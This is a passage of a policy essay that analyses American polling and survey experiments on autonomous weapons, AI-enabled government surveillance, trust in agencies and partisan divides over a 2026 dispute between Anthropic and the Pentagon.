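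Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about AI that advises leaders on strategic decisions in the "war room". But the scenario mentions only a new technology used by Army forces, so officers may have pictured a drone or a targeting program. Lushenko also defines trust narrowly, as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and leaves aside whether using it is right.

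### Responsibility and blame

In an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, people who read that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths chose an autonomous drone about as often as people who read only that the risks were equal. Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a "responsibility gap": an operator cannot foresee exactly what the machine will attack, and the machine cannot stand trial, so perhaps nobody answers for a massacre. If this worry drove public opposition, naming responsible officers should have softened it.

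In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, however, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths from an autonomous drone than for deaths from a piloted one, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. These people were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone. The researchers acknowledge that a sentence about accountable officers may be too little to reassure anyone. People may also have little faith in accountability for any drone strike, in which case they would not see the autonomous drone as worse in this respect.

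*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how the work was divided between machine and human, and measured people's trust in the system and how much they blamed the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians. As the machine's autonomy rose, people blamed the operator less and placed less interpersonal trust in the operator, the kind one has in a person rather than a tool. Their trust in the system's reliability barely changed.

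The finding on reliability seems to conflict with the guesses of 55% and 37%. This may be because the people who made those guesses compared a piloted and an autonomous drone side by side, which invited them to rank the two. People who judge a single system may not consider whether a human would do better.

The drop in blame may affect government more than public opinion. If the public blames the operator less as the machine takes over, the pressure to find out what went wrong has to fall on someone else, such as the commander who launched the weapon, the officials who approved it or the company that built it. They are all harder to identify than a pilot at the controls, so Congress would need records of who approved what and when.

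### Dignity and principle

Some people would object to autonomous weapons no matter how much the technology improved. They believe that a machine does not understand what a human life is, so letting it decide to end one treats the victim as a data point. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka call such concerns non-contingent and worries about present-day failures contingent, which matches the distinction between principled and conditional opposition.

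To measure the principled concern, the researchers surveyed their participants again a month later, and 836 of the 999 replied. They asked how far people agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also described an autonomous machine for executing prisoners and asked whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously. People who scored higher on the three questions combined were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is only a correlation, since nobody can assign a belief in human dignity at random. The second question also nearly restates the drone choice, so some link was almost bound to appear.

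Many people who had scored high on dignity still chose the autonomous drone when the piloted one carried a modestly higher risk for civilians. Other answers suggest that mostly experts use the word "dignity" for what troubles people. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the drones, but 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill than for a pilot to do so. When participants in the control group explained their choice, some wrote that humans have compassion and computers do not, or that if a drone kills people, a human should be doing it. More wrote that a machine would confuse civilians with insurgents.

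People put morality higher when asked for their reasons. In a 2020 Ipsos survey of several countries, cited by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 66% of opponents of autonomous weapons said that letting machines make lethal decisions would "cross a moral line", and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable. In another survey they cite, 42% of opponents worried about technical failures. So opponents name the moral objection most often, but the accuracy figures had the most effect on people in the experiment. Jungherr and colleagues found something similar in their nine-country survey, where people endorsed an absolute principle and then gave a roughly neutral rating to a system that breaks it.

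One explanation is that people state principles loosely and make exceptions once lives are at stake. A person who says machines should never kill may mean that they should not kill carelessly. The other explanation is that the experiment pushed people towards weighing consequences, because it gave them numbers to compare and no moral argument. Political scientists were disputing this second explanation in 2016.

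### What a rival's weapons do to opinion

The Martens Clause, a passage in international law, refers to the "dictates of public conscience" as a limit on weapons that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch invoked it against autonomous weapons in 2012. In 2013, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, surveyed Americans to see whether the public objected to these weapons, and about 55% did. When asked to explain their views in their own words, most supporters said they wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

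Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania repeated a version of the question and added an experiment. Among participants given no extra information, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among participants who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Lushenko notes that international competition also raised support in this experiment, for both developing and using the weapons. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, because opposition depended on context.

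In *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons but no reasons to fear them, such as civilian deaths or a machine going haywire. Carpenter argued that conscience restrains people when their interests pull the other way, so one cannot measure it by telling them how much they stand to gain. Carpenter also pointed to the torture debate. Some Americans changed their minds when pollsters described a scenario in which torture would work, but most still opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency.

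In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had never claimed the experiment measured conscience. It tested whether the kinds of arguments politicians use could change opinion. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their answers to a neutral question may be passing reactions, and they form real opinions as leaders and campaigners present the issue. Some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. Horowitz left out a condition in which the weapons were less effective because Carpenter had already found opposition without one, and he expected such a condition to increase opposition further.

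Horowitz's defence seems sound for the narrow claim that opinion can move, but it does not show which way opinion would move if both sides were making their case. An experiment to test that would also need Carpenter's frightening scenarios. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that Horowitz found more support when a question was about costs and benefits instead of morals, even if it described the weapons as less effective than human forces. If that is right, merely discussing costs and benefits can push the moral question out of people's minds.

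Later polls found more support for military AI when the question supposed that rivals were developing it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,000 American internet users in August 2018. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that 30% supported developing AI for warfare, and that support rose to 45% if adversaries were developing it. Gallup asked 3,128 adults a similar question between 25 April and 5 May 2025, in a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. According to *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall), 39% supported developing autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it, but if other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios added that the share who "strongly" supported development rose by 13 points to 25% in that case.

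Support thus rose by about 15 points in both polls, although they were seven years apart and asked different samples differently worded questions. But Gallup's result does not come from a survey experiment. Vigers and Lall describe no random assignment, and they write that opinion shifted once Americans considered other nations, which suggests that the same people answered both questions. When a follow-up question changes one detail, some people will infer that the detail ought to matter and change their answer. Others may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the shift look smaller than it is. Asking separate random groups would have avoided both problems.

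The question may also not have given people anything new to think about. In the same survey, 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, so most respondents must already have believed that rivals were working on such weapons. The 39% may therefore reflect what Americans think when rivals are not on their minds, and the 53% what they think just after being reminded of them. *AI on the Battlefield?*, which analyses a survey of 2,500 Americans, likewise finds that support for autonomous weapons was higher among people who saw more competition from other countries, and among those with favourable views of American dominance and of AI generally.

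Lushenko had expected officers, too, to trust military AI more if adversaries were using it, but the study's summary of results doesn't list this among the influences on their trust. Officers may still care about China's progress. Every scenario already included a peer adversary, and a rival's weapon doesn't make one's own more reliable. An officer could want the United States to build a weapon because China has one, without trusting the weapon more. The public may think similarly. The Gallup question is also about development, and ITIF's survey showed that many Americans would research AI weapons without deploying them.

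### How long would the effects last?

Participants in a survey experiment read a fact and answer within minutes, but in politics that fact would be disputed. There is currently no agreed data from previous operations showing that an autonomous drone hits fewer civilians than a pilot does, and most of the evidence would come from the armed forces that wanted to use the drone. Carpenter recalled that polls about American drone strikes had been worded as if the strikes were legal and effective. When the political scientist Sarah Kreps removed those assumptions, support fell, and it fell further when the questions mentioned civilian casualties.

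Accidents would also affect opinion more in real life than in the questionnaire. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka point to evidence from psychology that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors. Automated systems have already made serious mistakes in war, such as when Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. An autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than humans on average and still lose public support after one widely publicised strike on a school. Its opponents might also lose support after years without such a strike.

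Familiarity with AI has so far done little to reduce opposition to AI weapons. Horowitz and colleagues compared representative samples of 1,000 Americans from 2018 and 2020. People who knew more about AI were more supportive of self-driving cars, robotic surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons, and opposition to military uses rose slightly between the two years. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on 3,152 adults surveyed in June, found that 68% now call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier, while trust in it stayed low. Gallup's 2025 figures, before any mention of rivals, also almost exactly match those Horowitz obtained in 2016 from people who had read no arguments. The samples and wording differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that opposition is fading on its own.

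A University of Maryland study in July and August 2025 was a better test of whether opinion survives debate, because it let 1,202 American adults hear both sides. It gave them a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against a treaty that would ban the development of lethal autonomous weapons and be enforced by an international agency. Experts from both sides had reviewed the text. At the end, 74% supported the treaty, down from 81% in 2024.

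That figure seems to conflict with Gallup's 53% for building the weapons if others do so first, but someone could hold both views. Many people drop their opposition when rivals build the weapons, and a treaty would remove that reason by binding China and Russia as well as the United States. These people object to disarming alone. Their opposition is a much better basis for limits that rivals share than for limits on the United States alone. It only weakly constrains a president or Congress making that decision, because officials can nearly always point to a rival that is ahead or soon will be.

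Principled opponents would hold out in either case, but their number is uncertain. They cannot be counted from the third of participants who kept the piloted drone despite the evidence, or from the 32% who still opposed development in Gallup's poll after considering rivals, because each group must also include people who did not believe the premise or who thought that copying a rival would make war more likely. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that limits on autonomous weapons may not last if the weapons prove more accurate than people, because the public would then support their use. They advise campaigners to argue from immorality as well as from accidents, since a campaign based on accidents alone would lose its case once the machines improved.

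## How far do people trust government agencies with AI surveillance?

American voters seem to object more strongly to AI surveillance, which can affect anyone with a phone, than to autonomous weapons, the other use that Anthropic refused to permit. In March 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress (2026) asked likely voters whether the government should be able to compel AI companies to give it unrestricted access to their technology. Fifty-three percent disagreed when the purpose was military operations, and 66% when it was analysing citizens' personal data.

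### What AI adds to surveillance

Governments collected phone records, bank transfers and camera footage long before AI, but nobody looked at most of it because agencies had too few staff. An agency would need 125,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts to spend one hour a day on each of a million people. This shortage protected most citizens regardless of the law, since agencies had to save their analysts for the few people they already suspected.

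AI weakens that protection partly by making it easier to join records that different organisations hold. A file of phone locations usually identifies each phone by an advertising number, not its owner's name. But a phone's location at night is normally its owner's home, and a property register can link that address to a name. The name then leads to the owner's purchases, social media posts and car movements recorded by number-plate cameras. Older software could do some of this with tidy records, but language models can also read untidy ones. They summarise messages in dozens of languages, describe photographs and answer plain-English questions, such as which people in a town visited a certain clinic last month and also complained online about the government.

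Mistakes also increase with the number of people watched. Suppose 100 people in a population of ten million are planning an attack, and a system classifies both plotters and innocent people correctly 99% of the time. It would flag 99 of the plotters, along with about 100,000 innocent people. An agency that acted on every flag would harm many citizens even if all its staff were honest.

### The data that agencies can buy

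The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police normally need a judge's warrant before they search a home or read someone's email. In 2018, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police also generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records.

That ruling was about records that the government demands. Many phone apps also collect locations, which data brokers gather and sell to advertisers, investors and other customers. Some agencies believe they can buy these records without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden's office, and said its staff had searched Americans' phone locations in purchased data five times in two and a half years. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customer records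 to the government in most cases, but it predates today's broker trade and does not cover most brokers.

Agencies can argue that it would be odd to forbid only the US government from buying personal data when foreign intelligence services and marketing firms can buy the same data. Critics can reply that the government, unlike a marketing firm, has the power to arrest people. In a report declassified in June 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence found purchased data useful for intelligence work but warned that it now covers nearly everyone and includes sensitive details that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. *Carpenter* did not settle whether the Fourth Amendment limits such purchases, and the justices said they were not considering collection for national security.

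This gap explains much of the fight over the phrase "any lawful use", because a model supplied on those terms could analyse any records an agency had lawfully bought.

In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police run automated analysis across their stored records, because the laws set too low a threshold for using it. The court treated the analysis as an intrusion in its own right, even though the police already held the data. Hesse's police were using a platform built by Palantir, the company behind Maven.

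### What Americans accept and reject

In ITIF's February survey, 54% of Americans called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and a violation of privacy and civil liberties, while 30% saw it as necessary for safety. 70% agreed that warrantless AI monitoring of Americans violates the Fourth Amendment. Courts may disagree if the government bought the data, in which case the purchases would be lawful but much of the public would see them as illegitimate.

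Only 46% said the government should be limited to using AI surveillance on specific targets with a warrant. This is well below 70%, but some of the others presumably want no AI surveillance at all.

Poll results vary greatly with how the question describes who is under surveillance. In a March poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens", and 24% said it should. Most of the 62% chose "definitely not". Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found Americans almost evenly divided on AI surveillance "for security purposes". That phrase may make people think of a terrorist suspect or an airport camera, whereas continuous tracking of citizens would include the respondents themselves.

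YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026), a June survey of 1,003 adult citizens, gives good evidence that people's acceptance of government monitoring depends on who is being monitored. Three-quarters of respondents found it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, and 69% said the same of suspected domestic extremists, but only 24% said so of "U.S. citizens" in general. YouGov also asked about thirteen types of information, including emails, bank transactions and browsing history. For a citizen's GPS location, 6% thought monitoring always acceptable, 22% never acceptable, and 60% acceptable only when the person is under investigation for a crime.

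Most people thus seem to hold something close to the warrant rule, that an agency should suspect someone before searching them. AI surveillance of a whole population searches everyone to find out whom to suspect. A promise that analysts will look closely only at the people the software flags would not remove this objection, because the software would still search everyone. But only one of the published YouGov questions mentions AI, a transparency item about its use in government decisions, so extending the rule to AI surveillance is an inference.

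Many people think the government is already breaking that rule. In the same survey, 27% believed it was monitoring their location, though few of them can be under criminal investigation. Another 30% thought it was monitoring other people's locations but not theirs. A quarter of respondents said they had at some point decided against posting or sending something because the government might be watching.

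In March, Data for Progress polled 1,251 likely voters for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance. Respondents first read that the federal government says it needs AI to identify threats to national security, and that some companies object to supplying technology that could analyse Americans' location tracking, web browsing and phone records. After reading this, 29% agreed that officials should have the power to force these firms to give "unrestricted access to this technology for use in analyzing citizens' personal data", while 66% disagreed, including 43% who disagreed strongly.

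The statement combines compulsion with unrestricted access, so a voter who would let the FBI use AI under a warrant had good reason to disagree. Some of the 66% who disagreed may therefore accept narrower powers. The military version of the question had the same fault, so the 13-point difference between the two is more informative. That difference may still overstate how much more people object to surveillance than to military use, because the introduction to the military version mentioned keeping an advantage over China and Russia. Reminders of rivals tend to raise support for military AI.

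The poll's third question described a debate in Congress over whether to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), in which some members wanted to stop the government from buying Americans' personal information from data brokers without a court order. Among voters, 37% supported renewal with limits on these purchases, 37% opposed any renewal, and only 12% wanted to renew the law as it stood.

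Only half of the 74% chose to stop warrantless purchases. The other 37% chose to let FISA lapse, which would leave the purchases untouched because agencies do not need FISA to buy commercial data. The question also described FISA as a law that allows some surveillance without a warrant, but did not mention that the warrantless programme targets foreigners abroad or that other parts of the law require a court's approval. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) more precisely identifies the provision due to expire on 20 April as Section 702, which authorises that programme. The answers clearly show a general dislike of surveillance, but few voters can have known which law governs what.

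Opinion on trading privacy for security is less stable. When YouGov (2025) asked whether people would sacrifice more privacy if it meant less crime and terrorism, 42% said they would, up from 35% in March 2017. By June 2026 the figure was 34%, with 38% unwilling and 28% unsure. The three polls can't show whether the 2025 rise was temporary or whether events in the following year persuaded some people that they would be giving up too much privacy.

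### Which agencies people trust

In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 26% of adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools "without abusing them or violating Americans' rights". Another 61% had little or no trust, including 35% who had none. This distrust is about misuse, so making the AI more accurate would not address it. In the same poll, 57% favoured limits on the government's AI surveillance and 26% opposed them.

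People's worries about abuse seem to be partly about politics. In YouGov's June survey, 72% were very or somewhat concerned that the government could use surveillance powers to target political opponents or suppress dissent. In a survey by PRRI, a non-profit research institute, 67% agreed that Americans' right to criticise the government without fear of punishment seems less protected than in earlier years (*Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration*, 2026).

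Federal agencies have very different reputations and jobs. In June, YouGov asked how often technology companies should share customers' data when a particular agency requests it. The table shows the answers alongside February ratings from YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026). Each rating is the share of people who find an agency trustworthy minus the share who find it untrustworthy.

| Agency | Net trust, February | Companies should always or usually share data, June | Companies should rarely or never share data, June |
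|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | −2 | 35% | 31% |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | +8 | 30% | 35% |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | −24 | 27% | 44% |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | +5 | 25% | 40% |

Respondents were more willing to let companies give data to the FBI than to the CDC, even though they trusted the CDC more in general. People seem to consider whether an agency's job gives it a reason to see private records, and catching criminals is a more familiar reason than tracking disease. General reputation does matter for ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Nearly a third of respondents said companies should never give ICE data, about twice the share who said so of the FBI.

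Other surveys also put ICE last. *Americans' Views of ICE Grow More Negative* (Cerda, 2026) reported in October that 56% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of the agency. In the same Pew Research Center polling, described in *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026), 48% viewed the FBI favourably and 36% unfavourably. Views of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, were almost evenly split, at 43% favourable and 42% unfavourable. The Department of Justice was viewed favourably by 40% and unfavourably by 45%. In an April poll of registered voters by the online magazine The Argument (2026), 45% viewed the CIA favourably and 70% viewed local police favourably.

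Few of these figures concern AI, but they suggest that a rule for "government surveillance" would group together bodies that the public regards very differently. The intelligence agencies are not especially distrusted. In YouGov's February survey, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had a net score of zero, compared with −10 for the CIA. About 29% called the NSA neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy and 13% didn't know, perhaps because its secrecy left them little to judge it by.

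The companies that build the models are no more popular. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that 20% of Americans have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, the lowest since Gallup began asking in 2020. The share with very little or none rose from 32% to 41% in a year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% trust businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that voters consider Big Tech a greater threat to the country than big government.

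In ITIF's survey, 67% said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wants to use them differently. Asked to choose, 53% favored letting AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, while 29% favored requiring them to give the military full access. People can support these limits without trusting the companies. Someone can welcome a company's refusal to help with surveillance and still expect it to mishandle their own data. People who trust none of the institutions that can already block surveillance also have little to lose by supporting one more veto.

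### Why does confidence in the military not extend to AI?

The armed forces are a puzzling exception. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 adults, 61% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military. Among 17 institutions, only small business ranked higher, and the police came third with 45%. Confidence in the military was 82% in 2003 and 2009, but it has stayed between 60% and 64% since 2022, and the Iran war barely changed it.

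When ITIF asked whom people trust on AI decisions, 14% chose the military, the same share that chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics review board led with 22%, and 25% were not sure whom to trust.

Much of this gap probably comes from the question format. Gallup's respondents rated 17 institutions separately and could express confidence in all of them. ITIF's results look as if respondents could choose only one. In that case, someone who trusts the army but trusts a review board slightly more would count only towards the board. ITIF also described the topic as "AI decisions" in general, which could include hiring or medicine, where few people would think of consulting the military.

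But the format cannot explain why the military tied with AI companies. In Gallup's poll, three times as many people were confident in the military as in large technology companies. If people had carried their general confidence over to AI, the military should have been far ahead in ITIF's survey too. The label may explain some of the tie, since "AI companies" may sound more expert than "large technology companies". I suspect expertise is the main reason. An AI company at least knows how its model works, and most people in the same survey doubted that AI was ready for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

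Another possible reason is that people admire soldiers more than the department that commands them. *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* (Maese) reports that 70% of Americans have a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in military veterans. In YouGov's February survey, taken more than two weeks before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, only 35% called the "Department of Defense" trustworthy, and 33% called it untrustworthy. In October, *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that Gallup's job rating of the Defense Department had fallen to a new low, as had those of the State and Justice Departments. State and Justice were each at 27% positive, according to *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

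This distinction matters for AI because department officials sign the contracts and write the rules, while soldiers use the systems they are given. It does not fully explain the puzzle, since ITIF asked about "the military" and respondents may have been thinking of soldiers.

Confidence in the military is also less solid than Gallup's 61% suggests. *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026) reports that the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in it fell from 70% in 2018 to 41% in 2026. The figures come from the Reagan Institute, a conservative policy institute that conducted its *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) just after the November midterm elections. Gallup's figure fell less over the same period, from 74% to 61%, but it also counts people who have "quite a lot" of confidence. Some of the decline in the Reagan Institute's figure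 may therefore come from people who still trust the military, but less strongly.

In Gallup's June poll, 88% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats were confident in the military. Gallup concludes that confidence in institutions now varies with who holds power. If that is right, many Democrats distrust the president who commands the forces, and their confidence would rise under a president they liked. Party alone cannot explain the 14% figure on AI, because even Democrats' confidence in the military is three times as high.

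I find it most convincing that the two questions are about different jobs. People can trust the army to fight and still want someone outside it to decide which machines it may use, just as they trust surgeons but expect somebody else to license them. That would explain why a review board came first. It would also fit the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 66% wanted the military to adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Those respondents expected the military to follow rules, which is different from trusting it to choose them. Testing this explanation would require asking the same people, on one scale, how much they trust the military to fight, to use AI and to set the limits on AI.

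It is hard to tell whether the puzzle exists in other democracies, though high confidence in the armed forces certainly does. Gallup's *Global Confidence in Institutions* (2026), based on surveys in more than 140 countries, reports median confidence of 72% in the military, higher than in courts, elections, banks or national governments. But those surveys include autocracies, where people may hesitate to criticise the army, and the question was not about AI. The nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues did ask about AI, but all six uses it covered were military, and none involved watching a country's own citizens.

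The review board's lead may also be fragile. The board is hypothetical, so it has never made an unpopular decision and no party has appointed its members, and it would lose some of that advantage once it existed. Giving it legal power over the Pentagon and protection from the president, who commands the Pentagon, would take an act of Congress. Congress ranks lowest of the institutions on Gallup's list, with 9% of Americans having a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it.

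## Where do the political parties agree, and where do they split?

Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate, so Congress can seldom limit military AI without support from both parties. Their voters agree on more than the fight over Anthropic suggests. In polls from early 2026, Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers about what the rules should be, but very different answers about whether a company or the military should get its way.

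### Principles and actors

The table below draws on five polls. ITIF ran its survey on 25 February, two days before Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic. The Program for Public Consultation, the University of Maryland group behind the 2025 treaty study, surveyed 2,509 adults nationally on 11–26 February for *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026). The other three polls date from 6–12 March, after Trump's order and early in the Iran war. One of them, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), surveyed 1,541 registered voters.

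| Position | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision before lethal force | ITIF | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| A treaty should ban weapons that fire without a direct human command | Program for Public Consultation | 82% | 81% | 1 |
| AI monitoring of Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment | ITIF | 74% | 71% | 3 |
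| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | ITIF | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be free to restrict uses such as surveillance, and not have to give the military full access | ITIF | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| The government should not use emergency laws to make AI companies comply | ITIF | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| The government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations | Data for Progress | 67% | 36% | 31 |
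| AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools | YouGov | 64% | 24% | 40 |
| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | Change Research | 78% | 14% | 64 |

Differences between polling firms cannot explain the whole pattern. ITIF asked the same people all five questions on the same day, and the gap between the parties still grew from zero to 28 points. As the questions grew more pointed, many Republicans took the opposing side rather than merely becoming unsure. In the last two rows, 47% of Republicans thought the military should be able to use AI tools any way it wants, and 62% sided with Hegseth, compared with 10% and 4% of Democrats.

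Republicans and Democrats agree on human control but split on using AI in targeting. In a Quinnipiac University poll, Republicans supported using AI to select military targets by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Republicans also supported military use of AI in surveillance for security purposes by 61% to 23%, and Democrats opposed it by 60% to 30%. A Republican who wants a person to approve every strike may still support using software to select possible targets.

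### Should companies or the military set the limits?

Overall, more Americans side with the AI companies than with the military, but few polls find a majority for either. YouGov (2026) found that 44% would let AI companies restrict military use, 25% would let the military use the tools any way it wants, and 32% were unsure. In the Change Research poll, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. ITIF found higher support for company limits, 53%, probably because its question mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, two unpopular uses.

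Many people would prefer a compromise. Change Research first asked, without naming Anthropic, what should happen when a company does not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. In response, 42% said the company should decide, 23% wanted the two sides to work something out, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous killing, 41% chose negotiating limits or safeguards, 12% would require the company to allow those uses, and 16% would ban it from doing business in the country. The wording of that question favours Anthropic, since few people would defend "mass surveillance". Still, the two harshest options, which were the closest to what the government had just threatened or done, drew 28%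 together.

Several Trump voters who opposed company limits told Change Research that a firm that takes a defence contract has agreed to let the government use what it bought. One compared Anthropic to a fork maker forbidding customers to eat right-handed, though the comparison is weaker for a model that its maker thinks will fail at the task. Their argument is about contracts, and a person could hold it under any president. Another respondent, an independent, wanted Congress to regulate when and how the government may use the technology, which would take the decision away from both the company and the administration.

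### Are voters following their leaders?

One likely cause of the split is cue-taking, in which people who know little about an issue adopt the position of a politician they trust, or reject that of one they distrust. A voter with no time to study procurement law may reasonably assume that the president they voted for is roughly right. The dispute suited cue-taking because it was new and technical, and more than half of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Then, on 27 February, Trump and Hegseth both came out against the company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

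The parties seem to have moved apart after that date, as they should have if cues mattered. Two days before the order, ITIF's question about company restrictions found support from 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans, a 15-point gap. YouGov's similar question in the second week of March found support from 64% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans, a 40-point gap that was mostly due to lower Republican support. Republican opinion on the dispute itself shows the same change. Among Republicans who had heard of it by 25 February, 44% thought penalising Anthropic was necessary and 39% called it government overreach. Two weeks later, Change Research found Republicans siding with Hegseth by more than four to one.

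These comparisons are rough. The polling firms asked different people different questions, and YouGov did not mention the unpopular uses that may have drawn some Republicans to the companies' side in February. The Iran war also began between the polls, and the public may be less patient during a war with a supplier that sets conditions. To measure the effect of the leaders' words properly, Morning Consult would have had to ask the same people ITIF's questions again in March.

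Cue-taking would also explain why the parties agree on human control. Republican voters had no signal to reject it, since the military itself says that humans make the final decisions, and Trump and Hegseth's attack on Anthropic was about its claim to a veto. If cue-taking is the reason, the agreement is less secure than 81% support in each party makes it look, because no Republican leader has yet challenged human control.

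But leaders cannot have created the whole split. The 28-point gap over emergency laws existed before Trump's order, although Hegseth had threatened to use one such law the day before the survey. A year earlier, Vigers and Lall had found that Republicans supported AI-enabled weapons more than Democrats did. Some of the difference may be older. Defense One's *AI has a political problem* describes a September 2023 study, from Biden's presidency, that found liberal-leaning news outlets wrote more negatively about AI than conservative-leaning ones, mainly because they worried that it would magnify social biases. News coverage is only indirect evidence about voters, but it suggests that Democrats had reasons to be wary of AI that did not depend on Trump.

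### Four rival explanations

People may answer questions about "the military" or "the government" based on how much they trust the president. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran* reports that 27% of Americans had a lot of trust in Trump to make the right decisions about using force abroad, with Republicans more trusting than others. Gallup's 46-point party gap in confidence in the military is consistent with this explanation. If it is right, Democrats would become the more trusting party under a Democratic president, even if no leader said anything about AI.

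Polls from before 2025 allow a partial test. In February 2024, under Biden, the Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters about rules for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or health care. It asked again under Trump, as the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. Support for each proposal changed as follows:

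| Proposal | Democrats, 2024 → 2025 | Republicans, 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI programs must pass a government test before use | 88% → 81% | 76% → 84% |
| The government may audit programs already in use | 82% → 78% | 74% → 82% |
| Companies must disclose training information to the government on request | 81% → 76% | 67% → 77% |

Each of these rules gives the government more power. Once Republicans held the White House, support for the rules rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. Democrats had been 8 to 14 points more supportive than Republicans, but Republicans became slightly more supportive than Democrats. If voters were following their party's leaders, Republican support should have fallen, because the White House had just published a plan opposing AI regulation. But respondents had read briefings first, so they had less need than most voters to rely on their party's position.

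The swing was modest, and by February 2026 Democrats were about four points ahead again on tests and audits, with Trump still in office. Part of the swing may come from polling all adults instead of registered voters. Polls collected in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* hint at a similar pattern. In August 2024, 65% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In April 2025, 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough. The later question asked people to grade the government then in office, so it brought out feelings about Trump.

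The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, by contrast, hardly divided the parties under either president. In 2024, 85% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported it, and in 2025, 77% and 75% did. Opinion on the treaty does not seem to depend much on who is president. None of these surveys asked under Biden whether a company could refuse the Pentagon, so there is no baseline from a Democratic presidency for the question that now divides the parties most.

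Republicans may simply be more hawkish, wanting a stronger military and fewer obstacles to it. In July, YouGov found that 65% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats favoured raising the defence budget from $891 billion to $1.14 trillion. In a nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues, support for military AI rose with hawkishness, though less than with optimism about AI.

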